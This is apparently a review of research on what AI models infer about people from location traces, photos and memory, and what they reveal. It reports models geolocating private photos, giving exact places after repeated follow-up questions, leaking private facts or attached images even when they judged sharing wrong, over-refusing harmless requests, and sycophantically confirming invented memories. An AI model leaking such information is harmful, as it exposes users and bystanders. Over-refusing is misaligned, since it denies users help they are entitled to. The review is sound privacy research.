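The paper does not report what always naming the most common group would score. The model that did best on income scored much lower, 0.133 out of 1, on a stricter measure that gives every group equal weight. The dataset, NUMOSIM, is also synthetic, although the abstract refers to "real-world trajectory data". The models may therefore have partly recovered the assumptions that its makers used to generate people's movements.

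Xie and colleagues had the models list facts and interpret the person's lifestyle before guessing. Leaving out either step lowered accuracy on income by less than half a percentage point.

Wang and colleagues used records of 5,000 real people living in Shenzhen, covering one week in March 2024. A conventional statistical model predicted personal characteristics from 18 measures of each person's movements, such as how far they traveled and how often they returned to the same places. The researchers scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person with a characteristic above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.708 for above-median income, but only 0.559 for gender, 0.555 for being 40 or older and 0.545 for white-collar work.

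A week of movement therefore helped moderately in predicting income and hardly at all in predicting occupation. The data provider supplied the labels, and the measures summarized people's movements without naming every place. If a model's input showed that someone spends each weekday in a school, it might predict occupation much better, though it would still have to distinguish a teacher from a cook.

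#### Predicting the next stop

In the same study, Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose from a list of 100 places where each of 1,000 people would go next after 2 p.m. on a Monday. It was right 5.6% of the time with no data from earlier days and 18.5% with six days of history. A simple rule based on how often and how recently the person had visited each place was right 33.0% of the time.

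The 99 wrong answers in that comparison were places close to the person's current position, so the real destination was the farthest option in about 62% of cases. Always choosing the farthest place would have beaten every model. When the researchers used popular places as the wrong answers instead, the newer GPT-5.5 reached 64.3% on 300 people, compared with 43.8% for the simple rule. Neither test is good evidence of how well language models predict routines.

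Adding each person's age, gender, occupation and income to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.5% to 19.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Swapping in another person's details lowered it by 5.4 points. For this task, storing a guess about a user's occupation would gain an assistant almost nothing if the guess was right and could make it less accurate if the guess was wrong.

### Recognizing the place in a photo

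In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell where ordinary pictures were taken. Their benchmark, DoxBench, has 500 photos they took with iPhones in six parts of California. Many imitate social media posts, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and some show a location only in a reflection. The researchers gave the photos to 13 models and to 268 people with little experience of the task.

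The table shows how often each gave a usable address, the median error of those answers, and the share of all photos placed within 564 meters, the distance California's privacy law uses to define a precise location.

| | Usable answers | Median error | Within 564 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
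| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |

GPT-4o has the smallest median error, but it answered for only about one photo in eight, and those were probably the easy ones. The last column counts every photo. By that measure, the best models precisely located about three times as many photos as the people did, but still failed to do so for four out of five.

Average accuracy in locating photos was 11 points lower for pictures of private homes without people than for pictures of recognizable people elsewhere. All the photos came from one state, so the distances may not apply to the rest of the world.

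Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) addressed that limitation in *Not Where You Think*, using 525 outdoor photos from six world regions, including 97 from DoxBench. They removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within a kilometer and 58.5% within 25 kilometers. Its median error was 9.2 kilometers, but a few wildly wrong guesses raised the mean to 521 kilometers. The study did not compare the model with people.

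The model had web search and instructions designed for the task. Another model, GPT-5-mini, placed 17.0% of photos within a kilometer of where they were taken when it used the full system, but 7.6% when the researchers simply asked it for the location. An assistant answering a casual question may therefore reveal less than these tests suggest, although a company could run the full system on stored pictures for less than 20 cents each.

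Shi and colleagues also found that climate and vegetation mostly helped identify the general region, while exact guesses depended on small local details such as signs. By editing a few of those details, they cut the share of Gemini's guesses that fell within a kilometer of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%. The edits took more than half a minute per photo. That delay could be acceptable to someone preparing a post, but the method would not help a wearer whose glasses send a picture to the model as soon as she asks a question.

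The newest results are similar. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,536 Flickr photos. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% within a kilometer of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. GeoRanker, a specialized system, did better at 32.7%, but it searches a database that contained other pictures by most of the same photographers. Removing those photographers' pictures lowered its score to 12.1%, while removing the same number of pictures mostly at random lowered it only to 25.1%.

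This is a flaw in a benchmark, because the system is partly recognizing the photographer, but it is a realistic advantage for a wearable assistant, which may keep thousands of its wearer's earlier pictures. Jiang and colleagues looked at 568 photos whose closest match in the database was by the same photographer. Copying the location of that match was accurate to within a kilometer 78.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the closest match by anyone else. An assistant with a good archive may therefore need very little skill at geography to recognize its wearer's usual places.

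In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that how precisely a model states a location should depend on what the picture shows.

### Combining the trace and the camera

When an assistant can already read the phone's location, recognizing a street from a photo adds little. The camera is more useful for showing what the wearer did there. A location trace may place her in a building with twelve tenants for forty minutes, while the camera shows which door she opened and whether she sat down as a customer or unpacked a toolbox. The trace may also clarify an image, for example by showing that an ordinary-looking waiting room belongs to a cancer center.

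The combination also weakens some privacy settings. A wearer who turns off location access but leaves the camera on may still reveal where she is. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* warns that someone can use a log of location queries to reconstruct a person's movements. A saved history of questions like "What is this building?" could reveal those movements too.

#### One week of visits

Suppose a woman's phone and glasses record a week of her life. The phone is at the same house every night, so the assistant infers that she lives there.

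| Day | Morning | Rest of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cancer center, 8:50–9:35 | Office until 5:30 |
| Tuesday | Cancer center, 8:52–9:30 | Office until 5:40, then a pharmacy |
| Wednesday | Cancer center, 8:49–9:40 | Office until 2:30, then home |
| Thursday | Cancer center, 8:51–9:33 | Home |
| Friday | Cancer center, 8:50–9:36 | Office until 5:30 |
| Saturday | Home | Supermarket |
| Sunday | Church, 10:25–11:45 | Home |

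Hospitals often give radiotherapy every weekday for several weeks, in short sessions at about the same time. The five morning visits fit that schedule, and they are too short for a job at the center. The pharmacy visit could have been for medicine to treat side effects. Treatment can be tiring, which would explain the early finish on Wednesday and the day at home on Thursday. An assistant could reasonably suspect that the woman has cancer, and it might also infer her religion from the church visit.

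Her phone would record exactly the same week if she were caring for her father. Suppose he lives with her and she drives him to his treatment, waits for him, takes him home and then goes to work. On Tuesday she collects his prescription. On Wednesday she leaves the office early to cook for him, and on Thursday she stays home because he feels unwell. On Sunday she takes him to church, where she reads a novel in the back row.

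The trace fits a patient and a companion equally well, so it cannot help the assistant choose between them. The probability that the woman is a patient depends on how common each is among people with such traces. Suppose that for every 100 patients who make such visits, 60 companions do too. The chance that she is a patient is then 100/160, or about 63%. A second week with the same pattern would leave that chance unchanged, because it would also fit both equally well.

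The camera could help. Suppose the glasses show the woman in the waiting room for the whole visit, and that this would happen with 80% of companions but only 10% of patients. That leaves 48 of the 60 companions and 10 of the 100 patients, so the chance that she is a patient falls to 10/58, or about 17%. A patient would probably take her glasses off for treatment, so a gap in the footage could suggest that she is a patient. But a companion might also take them off, out of respect for the people around her. And if the assistant correctly concludes that she is accompanying her father, it has inferred his illness instead of hers.

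Much of the help she might want does not depend on the answer. Because she regularly makes the same trip, the assistant can warn her about traffic at 8:20 on weekdays without working out what the building is for. If she asks whether a supplement is safe during radiotherapy, it can ask who the supplement is for.

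## Tests of whether models hold back or say too much

A model that recognizes the street in a photo can give the address, name only the city, or decline to answer. Its score on a test of inference does not show which it will do. Researchers test this by comparing models' answers with a standard for what a suitable answer would contain. A model can say too little or too much, and a single accuracy figure may not show which mistake it makes.

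### How precisely models state a location

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, built a benchmark called VLM-GeoPrivacy from 1,200 photos in public collections. About four in five show people. Annotators gave each photo one of three levels of disclosure granularity:

- no location, or nothing as specific as a country
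- the country or city
- the exact place

Before choosing, they answered six questions about the photo, such as whether the photographer meant to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the photo contained clues the photographer had probably overlooked. Their guidelines drew partly on privacy law. The default was to give no location for photos of homes, children, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events and illegal acts.

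Two annotators separately labeled 200 photos and agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They had trained on the same detailed rules, so their agreement shows that the rules were clear, but not that the public would agree with them.

Yang and colleagues then asked 14 models where each photo was taken. The table gives results for five of them. The last column covers only photos for which the annotators wanted no location given.

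| Model | Matched the label | Too precise | Too vague | Gave a location against the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 14 models, but not much higher than a program that refused every request. Such a program would match about 40% of the labels, because about 40% of the photos were labeled "no location".

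Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. Claude seldom revealed too much, but it often withheld locations that the annotators thought harmless to reveal. GPT-5 rarely withheld anything and gave a location for most of the photos where the annotators wanted it to give none.

When GPT-5 had to pick the right level from a list instead of answering the question about location, it chose correctly 49.0% of the time with no further help, close to its score when it simply answered. Adding the annotators' guidelines for choosing a level raised this to 54.8%, and adding the six questions about context as well raised it to 64.7%. The guidelines alone account for only about a third of the improvement. Showing GPT-5 three labeled examples of similar photos reduced its over-disclosure by 24.9%.

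Follow-up questions made o3 much more likely to reveal exactly where a photo was taken. Yang and colleagues asked for the country, then the city, then the exact place, building on the model's earlier replies. Among photos whose location the photographer did not seem to want to share, o3 gave an exact place for 34.7% after one question and 97.2% after the series. People often ask an assistant follow-up questions without meaning to trick it.

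All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but better perception is no reason to expect more restraint. Larger models and those that reason at length were better at working out where photos were taken, but not consistently better at judging how much to say. GPT-4.1-mini even did better at this than the larger GPT-4.1, probably because it was less sure of the locations and so declined more often.

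### Reading the right level from a model's internal activity

A model may reveal too much because it doesn't internally distinguish private scenes from public ones, or because it does but doesn't use the distinction. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for this distinction inside four small open models, using the same photos and labels. The models' answers matched the labels 28% to 47% of the time, while a simple readout of their internal activity matched them 54% to 59% of the time.

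As a model processes a photo and a question, each of its layers represents them as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues took this list from one layer just before the model produced the first word of its answer. They multiplied each number by its own fixed weight, added the results, and rounded the total to 0 for no location, 1 for the country or city, or 2 for the exact place. They set the weights using 717 labeled photos and tested them on 243 others.

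Some of the gap between the readout and the models' answers arose because the models were unfamiliar with the annotators' rules, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models can identify what they should say but say something else. The readout had learned from hundreds of the annotators' labels, while the models had not. When Chen and colleagues trained the models on answers written to fit the labels, the models' accuracy rose to between 49% and 64%, roughly the same range as the readout's. The readout does show that the information needed to apply those rules, at least roughly, is available before the model answers.

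Chen and colleagues used this in a method they call route-and-steer, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged:

1. **Route.** They average the hidden states for the photos at each level and find a direction, a, that runs from "exact place" through "country or city" to "no location". For a new photo with hidden state h, they calculate u = (h − h̄) · a, where h̄ is the average over all the photos used to build the method. A high u means the model should say little. Two cut-off values divide the scale into the three levels.
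2. **Steer.** While the model writes its answer, they replace each hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv. For "no location", v is the average state during answers that gave no location minus the average during answers that gave a country or city. For "exact place", they use the corresponding difference for exact answers. The number α sets the strength. If the route is "country or city", they change nothing.

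The method can therefore push a model to say more as well as less. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that were too precise, then the percentage that were too vague. The privacy prompt was a written policy on when to withhold a location, when to name the city and when to give the exact place.

| Model | Unmodified | Privacy prompt | Route-and-steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0 / 37.0 | 18.1 / 42.4 | 16.9 / 28.9 |
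| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6 / 9.1 | 41.7 / 9.5 | 30.7 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7 / 20.6 | 23.9 / 40.7 | 28.0 / 17.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 / 40.8 | 17.4 / 45.0 | 18.8 / 27.1 |

On Llama, the privacy prompt cut over-disclosure from 40.7% to 23.9% but doubled under-disclosure from 20.6% to 40.7%, so overall accuracy fell. The prompt had made the model more reluctant without making it more discerning. Steering reduced both errors on three of the four models. On Qwen3.5 it cut over-disclosure substantially while under-disclosure rose slightly. Accuracy after steering was between 54% and 59%. (The paper gives InstructBLIP's starting accuracy as 28.0% in one place and 33.0% in another, so the size of its gain is uncertain.)

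The router still chooses the wrong level for more than a third of the photos. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level, only 65% to 74% of the steered answers matched it. On Qwen3.5, telling the model in words which level the router had chosen was more accurate than altering the model's activity (65.4% against 58.5%).

Repeated requests for more detail could also reverse the benefit of steering. After such requests, the steered Qwen2.5-VL gave overly precise answers for 56.4% of photos, compared with 30.9% for the unmodified model. Refitting the router on examples of these requests lowered the steered model's rate to 33.3%.

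Chen and colleagues also used DoxBench, the collection of California photos that tests how well models find places. They converted its risk categories into the three levels and refitted the method. Steering improved every model's accuracy, to between 30% and 44%, but a model that always refused would have scored 64%.

### The same photo and a different person asking

VLM-GeoPrivacy's labels depend on the image, not on who is asking. Yang and colleagues had in mind a stranger who finds a photo online and asks a model where it was taken. Judging from the image alone makes sense in that situation, because the stranger may lie about why they are asking.

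Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses is lost on a residential street at night and asks where she is. She needs the exact address to call a taxi or an ambulance. The guidelines favor giving no location for residential areas, so a model trained or steered to follow them would tend to withhold it. Under contextual integrity, the appropriate answer changes because the recipient is now the person standing there rather than a stranger. The benchmark would count the helpful reply as over-disclosure.

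A maker cannot fix this just by trusting every request that comes from its glasses, because a stalker could put on a pair and look at someone else's photo on a screen. For the lost wearer, the assistant could instead use her phone's location, which gives her position without revealing where any photo was taken. That would not help if she asked about an old picture, because the assistant would still need other evidence that the picture is hers.

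### Filling in forms

Forms are a fairly simple way to test onward disclosure, because the researcher can mark each blank as one to fill or leave empty. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) gave models profiles of invented people, with up to 51 kinds of personal information, and asked the models to complete forms for 14 purposes, such as opening a bank account or subscribing to a shop's newsletter. Eight people judged which information each form needed. A fact counted as necessary only if none of them disagreed, though legal requirements overrode their judgment.

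The simplest assistant was a single model instructed to leave out anything inappropriate. Other designs added a supervisor, a separate model call that judged each field before it reached the form-filling model. In the most elaborate design, the supervisor first wrote an information flow card, a short description of the sender, recipient, subject, type of information, context, purpose and relevant norms. For example, one credit card application had a field for the applicant's gender. According to the card, a bank does not need this to check identity or creditworthiness, so the supervisor left the field blank.

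Working alone, Google's Gemini Ultra filled in 21% of the fields that should have stayed empty and correctly completed 79% of those that needed an answer. With flow cards, the figures were 1% and 86%. A supervisor that only answered yes or no, with no card, had already reduced leakage to 3%, so most of the reduction for that model came from separating the decision to fill in a field from the filling itself. The card made more difference to Mistral's small model, which leaked 77% alone, 38% with the yes-or-no supervisor and 6% with the card.

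The journal version, *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (2025), reaches the same favorable conclusion about prompting models to reason with the theory. The models are now old, but the division of labor is still a useful idea for a wearable assistant. The model that books a restaurant can't leak a suspected pregnancy if a supervisor withholds that information from it.

A form also lists every item needed, so filling one in is easier to get right than writing a message, where the writer has to decide which facts belong.

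### Messages written from a long memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested messages that models write on a user's behalf. They created ten fictional people, each with an average of 147 remembered facts about matters such as health, money, housing and relationships. Models wrote messages for each person in about 46 tasks, including applying for a loan and negotiating with a landlord. On average, a task required about seven of the facts, and 84 were inappropriate to share. The rest were debatable, so the researchers left them out of the scores.

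GPT-5 supplied the labels by judging every combination of fact and task ten times each from the viewpoints of a privacy enthusiast, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all the judgments agreed. This excludes many borderline cases, but the test still measures other models against GPT-5's judgments about discretion, and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested.

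The completeness score is the average share of necessary facts that a model included. The violation score is the share of facts that the model revealed where it should not have at least once across all of a person's tasks, with five attempts at each task. It is not the percentage of messages that contained a leak.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
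| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 had far fewer violations than Claude and included almost as much of the necessary information, so a model can leak less without becoming much less useful.

Some of the leaks were obvious. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, a message to a landlord mentioned the suspension of the tenant's nursing license, and a message to an employer's benefits office gave the case number of a divorce. Other mistakes were less obvious because the details were on the right subject but some weren't needed. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but it also revealed 14.3% of those it should have kept back.

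Leaks accumulate with use. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same tasks five times raised it to 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts on different attempts. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has about an 87% chance of leaking at least once in 200 independent messages. An assistant that writes several messages a day could reach 200 within a couple of months.

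The true leakage rate may be higher, because the judge, another AI model, counted a fact as leaked only if the message stated it explicitly and in full. It would not count a request for no raw fish, soft cheese or wine as disclosing a pregnancy.

More cautious instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made its messages less complete. In a test on one Qwen model, reasoning before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of necessary information. Adding more irrelevant private facts to GPT-5's memory steadily increased violations without improving the messages. This is a reason for a device that records all day to store fewer inferences.

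*Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same benchmark, warns that extra training for helpfulness can make a model volunteer private memories unrelated to the task, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the published dataset has no labels, so the original results may be hard to reproduce.

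### Pictures that an agent can attach

An assistant that handles images can leak a fact without stating it. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,026 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair involve the same picture, but sharing it is appropriate in only one. For example, it may be appropriate for a photographer to send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archive, but not to an employer screening that person for a job. A model that always shares, or never does, gets one story in each pair wrong.

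The researchers first asked the models whether sharing would be appropriate, then gave them simulated email, messaging and file storage and told them to finish the task. GPT-5 judged 89.7% of the cases correctly, but when it acted, it still leaked the picture or its contents in 56.9% of the cases where it should not have. GPT-4o judged 88.5% correctly and leaked visual information in 90.4% of the inappropriate cases. Text leaked much less often, and GPT-5 leaked it in 20.2% of the inappropriate cases.

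A correct answer to "Would it be all right to send this?" is therefore poor evidence that a model will refrain from sending it. One explanation may be that the test's stories make the picture useful for the task, which gives the agent a reason to share it. Agents have the same kind of reason to share in ordinary use.

In an average of 59% of the image leaks, the model just attached the file without describing what it showed. A filter that checked only the wording of outgoing messages would miss all of these leaks. If the wearer in the kitchen asks her assistant to send a friend the recipe, and it attaches the photo of her counter, the friend can read the label on the vitamins.

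Wang and Zhang tried several prompts to reduce the leaks. Telling Mistral Large 3 to reason step by step before sharing cut visual leakage from 82.1% to 8.6%, but the model then shared only 13.4% of the pictures it should have sent, down from 97.3%. Telling it to check the norms for the particular information flow worked far better overall, because leakage fell to 29.6% and the model still sent 92.0% of the appropriate pictures. The same check reduced leakage from 80.0% to 13.1% in a small Qwen model.

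GPT-4o wrote the stories and judged the results. Human raters mostly agreed with one another on whether sharing was appropriate, but hardly at all on whether the stories were realistic. The gap between the models' judgments and their actions is more convincing than the exact leakage rates.

### Answers that a whole group can see

When an assistant speaks to a group, anything it reveals has to be suitable for everyone present. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) simulates 562 group conversations among coworkers in teams of 20. The assistant speaks for one coworker and has notes from that person's private conversations. The notes mix sensitive facts, such as an illness or immigration status, with practical preferences that follow from them. At the end of each conversation, a colleague asks a reasonable question about scheduling, travel or workload.

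A good answer might say, without mentioning the illness, that the person can't take the late shift. Another AI model judged whether each answer revealed the private fact, directly or by strong implication, and whether it used at least one helpful detail from the notes. This definition of a leak is stricter than the one in CIMemories, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

To test whether the group setting itself led to more leaks, the researchers compared group answers with private replies to the person who had asked. In both settings, the instructions specified who should not receive the sensitive information. Six of the seven models leaked it more often in groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 9.9% of private replies and 23.5% of group replies, and GPT-5.5 in 14.2% and 26.7%.

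Without those instructions, leaks were even more common. The next table shows the full test, with and without extra privacy prompts. The medium and strict prompts come from CIMemories. PrivacyChecker is a prompt that breaks the decision into explicit steps.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 leaked | GPT-5.5 useful | Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked | Gemini 2.5 Pro useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 82.0% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
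| Medium | 24.5% | 80.4% | 29.1% | 68.7% |
| Strict | 9.3% | 65.8% | 9.2% | 65.8% |
| PrivacyChecker | 12.9% | 71.9% | 17.9% | 73.7% |

Some of these prompts seem worthwhile despite the loss of usefulness that Ruzzetti and colleagues emphasize. The medium prompt halved GPT-5.5's leaks and lowered its usefulness by less than two points. PrivacyChecker halved Gemini's leaks and lowered its usefulness by about one point. Small open models benefited less from the medium and strict prompts. With no extra prompt, they leaked in 58% to 69% of conversations, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect privacy by running a small model on the device.

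The researchers also asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the conversations to find out why they leaked information. The small Llama models often lost track of who was taking part. Stronger models usually kept track, but they misjudged whether the whole group should hear the fact, or judged correctly and revealed it anyway.

MuPPET gives the model a written list of participants. A pendant with a speaker has to work out who is in the room from voices and footsteps, and it may miss a guest who hasn't spoken. Its maker should therefore expect at least the difficulties found in MuPPET, plus mistakes about who is listening.

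### Remembered facts that do not belong in the answer

A fact can also be out of place in an answer that only the user will see. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of over-personalization with 1,700 test items based on long conversations involving 20 people. It checks for irrelevant personal references, nearly identical answers to different questions, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Higher scores mean fewer of these faults.

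Adding a memory system lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory system, 77.6 with one that looked up passages from past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, which builds summaries of the user. The difference between the two memory systems is more informative than the near-perfect score without one, because a model with no personal facts can hardly bring them up.

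Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems supplied old facts even when none was relevant, and the models gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Matching memories to the question by topic did not solve this, because some test questions only appeared to concern the user's interests, and the systems found closely related memories that still did not belong in the answer. For example, a person who likes hiking may ask how mountains form without wanting a reply about their own trips.

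Memory systems also made models more likely to confirm things that had never happened. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting invented memories fell from 68.5 without a memory system to between 22 and 27 with one. An assistant with memory may answer yes when a user asks "Didn't I tell you I was allergic to that?", even if the user never mentioned it.

Better recall did not reduce over-personalization. With GPT-4o-mini, the MEMOS system correctly answered 77.9% of questions about past conversations, against 48.7% for the simple lookup system, but it did worse on over-personalization, scoring 41.9 against 56.0. Filtering or compressing the memories afterward only partly reduced the problem and often made useful personalization worse.

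*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models let memories from one area of a user's life leak into another, and whether those memories make them more sycophantic. *BenchPreS* tests whether models leave out a user's usual preferences when they don't suit a message to someone else. Even leading models struggled with this, and those that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them more often.

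In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had models work out what the user meant before deciding which memories to use. They report that this fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. Google has admitted personalization errors in its own products, so the problem occurs outside tests too.

Most of these tests assume that the researcher can say when a memory belongs in an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead showed users several responses that used memory in different ways, collected their preferences, and trained a model to predict them. This method seems better suited to judging silent use, since people reasonably differ over whether they want an assistant to consider their health when it plans a meal.

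### Speaking without a request

OP-Bench and similar benchmarks begin with a question from the user. Tests of proactive assistants do not, but PRISM scores offers of help, and the benchmark built on unscripted conversations scores timing. A remark could score well on both and still reveal something the user did not want to hear.

None of these tests measures how often an assistant that has watched continuous video from a wearer for days would tell her something she never stated and did not ask about, or whether she would be glad it did. CIMemories and MuPPET give the model private facts as text and test what it discloses to other people. VLM-GeoPrivacy asks the model a direct question about a single photo.

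The paired design of MPCI-Bench would suit a test of when an assistant should volunteer what it infers. Researchers could film the same kitchen counter with the wearer alone and then with a guest at the table, or with only a bottle of vitamins on it and then with a clinic letter addressed to her as well. The assistant could stay silent, ask a general question or state its conclusion. The wearer would have to judge the result, because an annotator cannot tell from the video whether she wants to talk about the bottle. The recordings would also have to cover whole days, because an error rate that looks low on a few hundred short clips can still mean frequent unwelcome remarks in daily use.

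## Surveys and trials with users

Whether a remark is welcome depends on the person who hears it, so researchers have asked potential users what they would want. Some studies describe an imaginary device and ask what it should do. Others let people try an assistant, or show them what a model has inferred from their own data.

### Letting an assistant listen

For *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (2019), Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues surveyed 178 people in the United States in January 2019, before such devices were on the market. Each participant read a description of an imaginary assistant and then listened to about two minutes of a real conversation recorded by linguists. Participants imagined being one of the speakers, suggested services the assistant could offer, and decided whether it could use the conversation to provide each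 one.

Participants would have refused to share any of the conversation for 47% of the 517 services, shared part of it for 25% and shared all of it for 28%. They had thought of these services themselves and rated most of them useful, so a refusal rate of nearly half is high. About 30% of participants refused everything, 39% allowed some use for every service, and the rest decided case by case. Any single default would therefore be wrong for a large share of users.

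In an example much like the one about the vitamins on the counter, participants heard people discuss a pregnancy while preparing dinner. Some rejected recommendations for baby products because the conversation was mainly about dinner.

Three years later, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman let people try something similar (*Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, 2022). They invited 23 pairs of people who knew each other to talk over a video call about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a vacation. A shared screen showed weather forecasts, ticket prices and other search results that nobody had asked for. A researcher secretly played the assistant, listening to the conversation, typing searches and pasting in the results, usually with a delay of 5 to 25 seconds.

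All but a few participants said they would adopt such an assistant. Few mentioned privacy at first. When the interviewers asked about it, participants worried most that the assistant would do something they disapproved of, such as buying tickets or messaging friends. They most wanted to protect financial details, and only two mentioned medical information. Several pairs worried about secrets at home. One participant imagined planning a surprise dinner for a partner and the assistant "blurting out next week's plans".

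These results don't show that trying an assistant makes people more accepting of it. The survey used recordings that about three-quarters of participants found somewhat or very sensitive, while the trial's topics gave the assistant little chance to display anything embarrassing. About two-thirds of the trial's participants already used smart speakers, and in the survey, smart speaker owners were more willing to share.

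In the first session of the trial, the assistant asked permission every time before using something it had heard, and everyone found this annoying. Only five people in the survey had mentioned interruptions. Trial participants generally cared more about an uninterrupted conversation than about precise control over what the assistant heard, which counts against an assistant that asks before using each inference.

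### Seeing what a model has inferred

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to inferences about their own lives. The researchers paid 465 Americans to install an app that read their calendar, contacts, current location and at least ten photos. Two open models searched this data for sensitive facts, and the app showed each person five of the results. The app imitated an advertising company's system, so participants judged the inferences without getting any help in return.

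Participants rated 49% of the inferences completely accurate and 18% extremely inaccurate. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate ones but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, which contradicts the common idea that people find correct guesses creepy and wrong ones reassuring. People often disliked being misdescribed. For example, one participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. About 12% of the inaccurate inferences were true of someone else, such as a husband with a higher income. A wearable assistant would make the same mistake if it assumed that a flatmate's vitamins belonged to the wearer.

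Even so, people did not feel comfortable with a third of the accurate inferences. The 66% they were comfortable with is below the 80% threshold in the earlier pregnancy example. That figure also covers every topic, including jobs and hobbies, and someone can be comfortable with an inference without wanting to hear it over dinner. When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was sensitive or private.

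*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller and more detailed study of 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers built a tool that inferred unstated information about each person from their past chats, and participants rated 215 of these inferences. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and people reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were uncomfortable with about 9% of the inferences they considered accurate and roughly two-thirds of those they considered inaccurate.

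People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Average comfort was 4.82 for inferences that people rated lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those that were both. One woman, seeing an inference that she might be socially isolated, reacted with "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but had not expected the system to make it from her earlier chats.

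Always-watching assistants may cause more of this surprise, because the wearer did not type the evidence and may never have noticed it. Monteiro and colleagues' tool showed users which messages lay behind each inference, and users relied on this to decide what to correct or restrict. Glasses might have to keep the picture of the counter to give a similar explanation, so their maker would have to choose between explaining an inference and deleting its source.

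Participants thought about 14% of the system's accurate inferences were not worth having. One, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another was less bothered by visible recommendations based on an inference than by the assistant changing how it talked to them: "I think that's when it gets creepy." This is one person's view, but direct comments on assistants using inferences without saying so are rare.

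Reactions were stronger in *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 17 people in China about what models can infer from videos and photos they share. Fourteen talked about models working out locations. One person, whose street a model had identified from a photo of a pigeon, said "I was dumbfounded, felt like a complete privacy leak". Five described fear, shock or a sense of violation, while another found the same ability useful for identifying places. People also feared wrong conclusions, for instance that a model would assign them a religion because they shot a video near a religious landmark.

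These interviews relied on participants' memories and beliefs about AI, and 11 of the 17 participants were students. They still suggest that people would like an assistant to warn them, without being asked, about what others could learn about them while they can still prevent it. Ten participants wanted platforms to help protect their privacy automatically, and one imagined a model that highlights a logo, face or location that could give them away.

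### Speaking when someone else is in the room

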